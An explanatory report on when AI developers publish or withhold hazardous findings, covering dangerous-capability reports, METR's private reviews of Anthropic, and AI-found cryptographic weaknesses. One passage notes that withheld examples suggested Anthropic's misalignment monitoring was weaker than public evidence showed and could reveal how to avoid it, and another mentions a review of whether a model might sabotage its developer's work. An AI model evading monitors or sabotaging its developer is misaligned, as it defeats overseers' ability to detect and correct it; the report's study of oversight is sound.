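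None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues would have given credit for a sensitive item that a developer withheld, as long as the developer explained why and an independent party vouched for it. The developers could not have known this, because STREAM came out after their reports.

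Some of the omissions did nothing to prevent misuse. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although one of these comparisons favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Google DeepMind could have included the human scores without helping attackers, because they were already public.

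The format of a test can matter as much. On a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question, o3 and OpenAI's earlier model o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The test's designers later asked the models to select every correct answer, a harder task, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that an easy format might hide a difference between the models. Adding a sentence to explain this would have helped reviewers without helping attackers.

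Example questions need more care. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, including specific steps in making them. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer could print such a question with the pathogen, the genetic change and most of the answer blacked out. Readers would still see the kind of task and the length of answer it required. They would have to trust the developer that the example was typical, so the checklist also includes a statement on whether it is.

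Developers may have a third reason to keep test questions private, besides safety and commercial secrecy. If a test is on the internet, later models may learn the answers in training and score well without having the ability it measures. Publishing one question carries little of this risk.

The comparison covers only three reports from a ten-week period, and all three researchers had helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so the gaps they found in 2025 may since have narrowed.

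### The dispute over elicitation

Experts agree least about publishing elicitation details. Many of those the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish them, but there was too little agreement to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the guidelines suggest that developers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation and their general approach, such as giving the model tools, and share the rest only with trusted networks.

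An invented example in STREAM shows why reviewers want more than that. A model scores 47.3% on a test under standard conditions, but 63.7% with additional scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task), a larger computing budget and the best of five answers. Another example in the checklist treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. Under that cut-off, only the first score would be reassuring, although both come from the same model.

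A reviewer who learns only that the testers spent 200 hours and used tools can't tell which of the two results they would have reached. For full credit, McCaslin and colleagues ask for the sampling settings, the limits on time and computing, and, if possible, examples of the prompts. The settings and limits are little use to an attacker, who can easily try different settings. Prompts and custom tools are more useful, particularly if they took months to develop. A developer could therefore publish the settings and limits, and show the prompts and tools to an independent body that confirms the testing was thorough.

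### RAND's questions for a hazardous finding

General rules for reports don't settle what to do with one unexpected finding. At the research organisation RAND, Atanda and colleagues designed two questionnaires for biosecurity researchers. Researchers fill in the first, which takes less than half an hour, before a project is approved. Its questions are essentially these:

- Could the project uncover a new kind of hazard, produce a new example of a known one, or make a known one worse?
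- What is the dangerous information, who could exploit it, and how bad could the harm be?
- What could reduce the risk, and how does the team plan to share its results?
- What benefits would people lose if the team dropped the project or restricted the results?

The last question covers both defences against the hazard and unrelated benefits, such as a better treatment for a common disease. Researchers who answer no to the first question can skip the follow-up questions about the hazard.

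Researchers complete the second questionnaire, which takes about an hour, once the work is under way. Its questions cover how new and how accessible the information is, how likely misuse would be, and how well others could prevent it, detect it early or trace it to those responsible. Researchers repeat both questionnaires at the end of the project, before publication, because the most hazardous result may be one they did not expect.

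The researchers rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and look up the combination in a grid. The grid leads to one of four outcomes:

| Risk | What the researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Low | Continue the research, with no special restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous parts, such as the method or sensitive data |
| High | Share the results only with selected people who need them |
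| Critical | Do not do the research |

A finding with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2, for example, is an intermediate risk. Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid works worst for unlikely disasters, because it puts probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same category. If the harm would cost $10 billion, those probabilities give expected losses of $1 million and $100 million. They recommend estimating such cases directly.

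The team tested the questions in a simulated exercise and on RAND's own projects. This shows that researchers can use the forms, but not that the forms lead to better decisions. RAND's leaders may call in outside experts but make the final decision themselves, so outsiders have no way to challenge it.

### A ladder that says who sees what, and when

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, from July 2026, gives outsiders a larger role. Its "disclosure ladder" has four levels, numbered 0 to 3, that describe who receives the material and when. They are separate from the four levels of detail used elsewhere in this subject, which describe how much the material reveals.

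| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| 0. Public | Code, test procedures, overall results and, where the law allows, data |
| 1. Public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, attack details or the model itself, and a recorded reason for the redactions |
| 2. Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to approved outsiders who will repeat or attack the tests |
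| 3. Delayed release | At first, only the fact that they are withholding something and why. The material follows when the risk has fallen or a defence exists |

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers who want to withhold something explain who could misuse it and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access would be enough. They would also have to choose a level of restriction and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. A missing answer would be a reason to refuse the restriction. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and at least half of the people hearing the challenge would have to be new to the case.

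A small pilot in the same paper suggests that controlled access would change current practice considerably. None of the ten AI alignment papers in the pilot cited outside work that replicated, audited or attacked its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that do could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified them. The ladder is still a proposal, and there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

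### How Anthropic handled unpatched flaws

In their April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues combined several of these approaches. They explained some patched flaws in full but gave only hashes and general descriptions for the unpatched ones.

The hashes let Anthropic delay releasing details while making any later change to them detectable. Suppose the company had only promised to describe a serious browser flaw once the vendor had fixed it. If the flaw turned out to be minor, Anthropic could have rewritten the description or described another flaw instead. With the hash, readers could detect either change by checking the released description against it.

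A company that hashes its documents can still choose which ones to reveal. It could hash 1,000 findings and publish only the best 100. A public ledger of every hash lets readers see that it has done this, because they can count the unpublished entries. They still can't tell whether an unpublished entry describes a serious flaw, a false alarm or a flaw that is waiting for a patch. Because so few of the flaws had patches in April, readers had to take nearly all the individual findings on trust.

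The method works because the details of most software flaws eventually become safe to publish. Correct instructions for making a biological virus may never be safe to publish, so the public might never be able to compare them with the hash. An independent laboratory could still read the document, confirm that it matches the hash and check that the instructions are correct.

### When the most informative evidence stays private

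Withholding evidence can give readers a wrong or incomplete picture even if everything published is true. The best examples come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them. Some concern how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers treat this ability as dangerous because it could leave too little time to prepare for new models.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative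 than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In October, METR also published a review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples withheld from the public led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Such examples may show how to avoid the monitoring, which can be a good safety reason to withhold them. But readers of the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

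The largest known gap between the evidence and the published report appeared in November 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential material from helping rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

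### What private access can and can't replace

Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered these gaps without private access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for the November assessment, METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

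Earlier reviews were smaller. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. For an updated review of a February report, METR also received an internal review, some results of monitoring for faster research, and the questions from a staff survey.

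The reviewers who had access still criticized the company's report. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-accelerated research. Among other problems, too few people had answered the survey for it to provide much evidence about the risk. The public could learn of this weakness even though Anthropic had not published all the evidence.

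The terms of a review affect how useful it is to outsiders. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly where the gaps were. They still had to rely on METR for most of the best evidence. Readers of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did not. That report stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted.

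Private review works best for questions with a clear answer. An independent body can confirm that a developer tested a model without its safeguards, or that a withheld transcript contains correct instructions. It works less well when experts could reasonably disagree. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its researchers, like Anthropic's, were uncertain how to combine it. The public can't find out whether other experts would have reached the same estimate.

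The public also cannot check whether a company showed its reviewers everything relevant. A second reviewer with the same access would help with differences of interpretation, but might miss the same undisclosed document. The experts in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and then audit it. They favoured a pool of independent evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to rely on one reviewer it knew to be sympathetic.

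### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Evidence that exploit code can help attackers is a reason to withhold that code, but not everything else a company would prefer to keep secret. Redactions made for different reasons differ in who would use the withheld information and when it could be released.

| Reason for withholding | Example | Who would use the information | When it could come out |
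|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, for a time | An unpatched flaw or a gap in a model's safeguards | Attackers | After the repair, once it has spread |
| Safety, perhaps permanently | Correct instructions for making a dangerous virus | Attackers | Possibly never |
| Protecting a test | The questions in a private benchmark | Developers, even by accident, when they train new models | When the test is no longer in use |
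| Commercial secrecy | Internal data on how a company speeds up its research | Competitors | When competitors know it or it is out of date |

Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions belongs mainly in the last row. The information might help another developer build better models, but it would not directly help someone attack a computer or grow a virus. A company could argue that faster competitors are also a safety problem, because they leave everyone less time to prepare. That argument is separate from misuse and would justify hiding almost any technical advance. It also matches the company's commercial interest, so withholding information on those grounds needs stronger outside scrutiny than withholding details of an unpatched flaw.

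Some material, such as a good elicitation method, falls into two rows because it could help both attackers and commercial competitors. Reed and colleagues mention both concerns as possible reasons why developers left the details out. The disclosure ladder uses the same four levels for both, but its first question, about who could misuse the material and how, has no good answer for an ordinary trade secret. A company that had to answer that question publicly for each redaction would find it harder to present a commercial decision as a safety measure.

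### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets rules for parts of dangerous-capability reports. It applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part when they release a new model. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

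SB 53 lets developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. Readers should therefore be able to tell when something has been removed, even when the reason is commercial.

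The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that could pose a "systemic risk". They may redact the report only if national security law requires it. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials receive the kind of examples that were missing from all three public reports in 2025.

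Signatories give the public less information, publishing a summary with a general description of the results and safeguards where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken the safeguards. Unlike SB 53, the Code's measure on public summaries does not require them to explain each removal, so readers may not learn which reason applied.

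Neither text requires a developer to publish test questions, prompts or transcripts. Jackson and colleagues point out that both also leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. A company can therefore meet its duty to publish by releasing a summary that an outside expert could not check.

The workshop participants also said that developers and evaluators who disclose a risk before there is a defence against it may face lawsuits or damage to their reputations, which discourages disclosure. They suggested legal protection for people who report such risks in good faith. This would remove one reason for secrecy that is unrelated to the risk of helping attackers, though developers would still have to decide how much detail to include.

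## Publishing and withholding weaknesses that AI found in cryptography

Within a week, Anthropic published one set of cryptographic findings in full and withheld the details of another. On 30 November 2026, it released four papers on lattice cryptography, with proofs that a computer can check. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

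Both sets of findings mainly concern public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that share no secret agree on a key and anyone check a digital signature. Each system depends on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and very hard to solve. For RSA the problem is factoring large numbers, and for elliptic-curve systems it involves points on a curve. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency, NIST, published the first "post-quantum" replacements in 2024 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

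### The attacks Anthropic published

In July, Anthropic had already published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature system that NIST was still evaluating. The other improved on an existing attack against AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data when both sides share a key, but it worked only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

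Neither attack affected a system in production, so users had nothing to replace, and NIST learned of the weakness in HAWK before people depended on the algorithm. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, because the world is moving to new algorithms.

The November papers concern the mathematics behind those new algorithms. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that one describes an attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The attack is a "quasi-polynomial" quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, so its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. For example, if the problem's size rises from 256 to 1,024, an exponential running time might go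 from 2^256 steps to 2^1024, while a quasi-polynomial one might go from 2^64 to 2^100.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers formed that month, assessed the papers in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography.

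Publishing these results helped people judge the lattice systems they were about to adopt as a replacement. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that lattice systems are easier targets for AI than RSA because mathematicians have studied them for less time, and that elliptic curves fall somewhere in between. If Anthropic had kept its attack secret, organisations would have chosen lattice systems without knowing about a significant advance against them.

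### What the companies withheld in December

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks and also breaks codes, gave the first official word of the other findings on 2 December. It told the operators of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use.

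Three days later, the companies confirmed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that these discoveries were theirs. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

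| | July papers | 30 November papers | 5 December announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies published | Two attacks | One attack and three results supporting security, with proofs | That weaknesses exist |
| Systems in use that the attack weakens | None | None, according to the outside panel | Some, which the companies did not name |
| Replacement | Not needed | Not needed | NIST's post-quantum standards |
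| Time needed to switch | None | None | About seven months for Anthropic and OpenAI, and years for many others |
| Who can check the claim | Anyone for HAWK, mainly experts for AES | Anyone can run the proof checker, but experts have to judge what the results mean | People with access to the findings |

The time it takes to switch algorithms is the best reason for treating the December findings differently. Changing an algorithm is harder than installing a patch on one machine, because the computers at both ends of a connection have to support the new one. US and British authorities aim to finish the switch by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If they had published a practical attack on 5 December,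 many users would have remained exposed for years.

Having a replacement also made it possible to warn people without naming the weak algorithm. The new standards replace both RSA and elliptic curves, so the basic advice is the same whichever one is weak. For a software flaw, by contrast, users have to know which program to patch.

### How the official advice hinted at the algorithm

In its guidance, the NSA told administrators who can't replace everything at once to look in particular for certain older algorithms, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda noticed that this wording singled out P-256, a smaller curve used across much of the internet, because it was not one of the exceptions. Other items on the list also pointed to curves of about 256 bits, and the list did not include RSA. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid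 Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes this analysis and adds that a source he considers reliable told him P-256 was broken.

Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was less specific than some others who commented. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reports that Prince said his company had been briefed, and that he advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He may have been cautious rather than hinting at what was found. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

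Advice specific enough to help administrators set priorities therefore gave attackers a good idea of where to look. Since AI agents can find a software flaw from little more than a rumour, a hint about the algorithm might save researchers with capable models a lot of work. But a hint may help less here, because finding a weakness in P-256 requires discovering new mathematics rather than locating a faulty line of code.

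Cryptographers also call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody could use the weakness in practice. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2^128 steps. The table shows how long it would take with some hypothetical improvements to the attack, on computers that perform a billion billion steps a second.

| Steps needed | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2^128, as expected | About 11 trillion years |
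| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About two weeks |

Cryptographers would call each of the last two attacks a break, but only the 2^80 attack would threaten anyone's messages. The companies have not published the number of steps their attacks need. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It isn't clear whether they would need the computing power to run a known attack or to search for a better one.

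This uncertainty may explain why the official warnings seemed to conflict. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both statements could be true if an attack is too expensive to run today but likely to become cheaper.

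### Checking a claim without seeing the method

Some attacks are easy to verify. Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours on a weaker version of the system, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is harder to check, because it only speeds up a calculation that would still take too long to finish. A machine-checked proof can help, but an expert has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means, because a computer could correctly verify a proof about a simplified lattice that no real system uses.

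Outsiders have neither code nor a proof for the December findings, so their best evidence is what officials have said. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's NCSC, called the discovery "new" and "valid" and said it posed no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed the NCSC, but it is unclear from Whitehouse's remarks whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves. Two companies also found weaknesses separately, which is further evidence that the problem is real.

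NIST's statement of 3 December is less helpful. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the lattice papers. NIST did not seem to address the private findings, but it did say it would soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the older algorithms.

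The companies could give outsiders more evidence without revealing how the attack works. They could publish a hash of the findings, as Anthropic does for unpatched software flaws, though the joint statement doesn't include one. If the attack is practical, outsiders could also create a key and challenge the companies to recover its secret part. Success would prove the attack works, but adversaries would also learn how strong it is. An attack that would take 40,000 years can't be demonstrated this way, except perhaps on a much smaller curve.

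### Messages that adversaries have already copied

The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they are able to. Delaying publication therefore has a different value in cryptography than in software. Patching a program stops the old flaw from working on that machine, but switching to new cryptography protects only the messages sent afterwards, because adversaries can keep attacking the ones they have already collected.

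An encrypted message that an adversary has copied stays safe only if it stops being sensitive before the adversary can decrypt it. Suppose that publishing a method would let an adversary decrypt today's messages in two years, while withholding it would delay this to five. Withholding it would then protect the messages that stop being sensitive between two and five years from now.

| Message sent today | How long it must stay secret | Method published | Method withheld |
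|---|---|---|---|
| Price in a sealed bid | 1 year | Safe | Safe |
| Plan for a new product | 4 years | Exposed for 2 years | Safe |
| Medical record | 30 years | Exposed for 28 years | Exposed for 25 years |

Withholding the method fully protects only the product plan. It does little for the medical record, which would have needed stronger encryption before it was sent. Each month a hospital delays switching to stronger encryption, an adversary can copy another month of records and eventually read them. For information that must stay secret for decades, warning people early to switch may therefore do more good than withholding the method, provided they act on the warning.

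Keeping a weakness secret for a time can fully protect digital signatures, even though it hardly protects encrypted messages that an attacker has already stored. An attacker gains little from collecting signatures in advance, and a forged signature is useful only while other computers still accept the old system. If everyone switches to a new system before an attacker works out how to forge signatures, the forgeries will not be accepted.

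### What a few months of secrecy are worth

In a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), Bruce Schneier wants OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose their findings. He argues that vagueness does not make anyone safer, and expects other researchers to reproduce the results soon, if they haven't already, with AI models that lack the companies' restrictions. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who formerly worked at Apple and Cloudflare, accepts that there are signs that others could reproduce the findings with existing AI, but thinks temporary secrecy still gives defenders time and reduces the potential harm.

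The two seem to disagree more about what happens before others find the attack than about whether others will find it. Schneier wrote on his blog that OpenAI was telling its researchers to stop working on cryptography, and that this would help for a few months until open models caught up. That delay could help a great deal if the companies that carry most internet traffic switch quickly.

In a hypothetical example, large companies carry 60% of the affected traffic and finish switching after seven months. The remaining 40% switches at a steady rate over four years. If the method becomes known after three months, 97.5% of traffic is still vulnerable, compared with about 34% if it becomes known after seven months. The four extra months of secrecy make a large difference only because the large companies finish switching in that time.

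EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve systems in October and that OpenAI reached largely the same finding a month later. Neither company has confirmed these dates. If OpenAI didn't know of Anthropic's result, another laboratory with similar models might also need only about a month to rediscover such a flaw. If OpenAI knew what Anthropic had found, the case would instead show how much a hint can help. Either way, groups with weaker models would presumably need longer.

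Secrecy also prevents outside experts from helping. Cryptographers who studied the attack might find that it extends to P-384, a curve the NSA still treats as acceptable, or that it is less serious than people feared. Some people are calling for publication so that independent experts can analyse the results. Soghoian understands that those who now know the details have promised to keep them secret. He suggests briefing cryptographers and letting them speak about the attack, and he wants NIST to speak for the government because many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

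Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies cited her argument in the statement where they withheld their methods. This is consistent, because her argument, as they summarise it, is about whether to do the research, and a company can look for weaknesses and warn people without publishing the attack. But if adversaries are likely to make the same discoveries, withholding the attack can only delay them.

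### Bitcoin and the cost of an incomplete warning

A vague warning affects people whose systems may not have the weakness. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve other than P-256, and the companies had not said whether the weakness affected that curve. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the government's warning, while shares in cybersecurity firms rose. On 5 December, the day of the joint statement, Bitcoin briefly rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

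Not all of the fall was due to withholding the name, because naming the curve might have pushed the price down further if the weakness does affect Bitcoin. Suppose investors see a 30% chance that it does, and think the price would then halve. A vague warning lowers the price by 15%. Full information would lower it by 50% or not at all, which also averages 15% at those odds. But people who sold after the vague warning will have lost money for nothing if Bitcoin turns out to be safe, and owners will have had too little reason to prepare if it isn't.

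Soghoian is more concerned about rushed upgrades. An organisation that doesn't know which of its systems are at risk may try to replace everything at once, with too little testing, and disable important services. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the warnings, which he called a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Publishing the attack's approximate cost without the method would help organisations decide who was right, but it would also help adversaries decide whether to look for the method.

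Rumours had spread before the government said anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were withholding important discoveries. The lattice papers seemed to end the speculation, but the NSA's warning revived it two days later. Tangermann (2026) then reported the news under the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, which went further than the NSA had. Complete silence would not have prevented the rumours, and it would have given users less reason to switch.

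### Reports since 5 December

The dispute has since moved from publishing the findings to controlling the research. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the US administration had asked AI companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It was unclear whether all of them had agreed. Reuters reported the same day that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography, according to Soghoian. The agency had also proposed requiring security clearances for any further work and getting a "first look" at the findings.

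Restricting research goes much further than withholding a method. If American companies stop looking for weaknesses, they can't warn anyone about the next one, while others remain free to keep looking. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that restrictions could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Fear of theft is a reason to protect the results, but it is a reason to stop the research only if the companies cannot keep the results secure.

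By 7 December, the companies had not named an algorithm. The public did not know what the attack would cost to run, whether it needed a quantum computer, or whether the NSA had known of the weakness before the companies reported it. Anthropic normally publishes the technical details of a software flaw a fixed time after the patch, but the joint statement set no date or condition for publishing the cryptographic methods.
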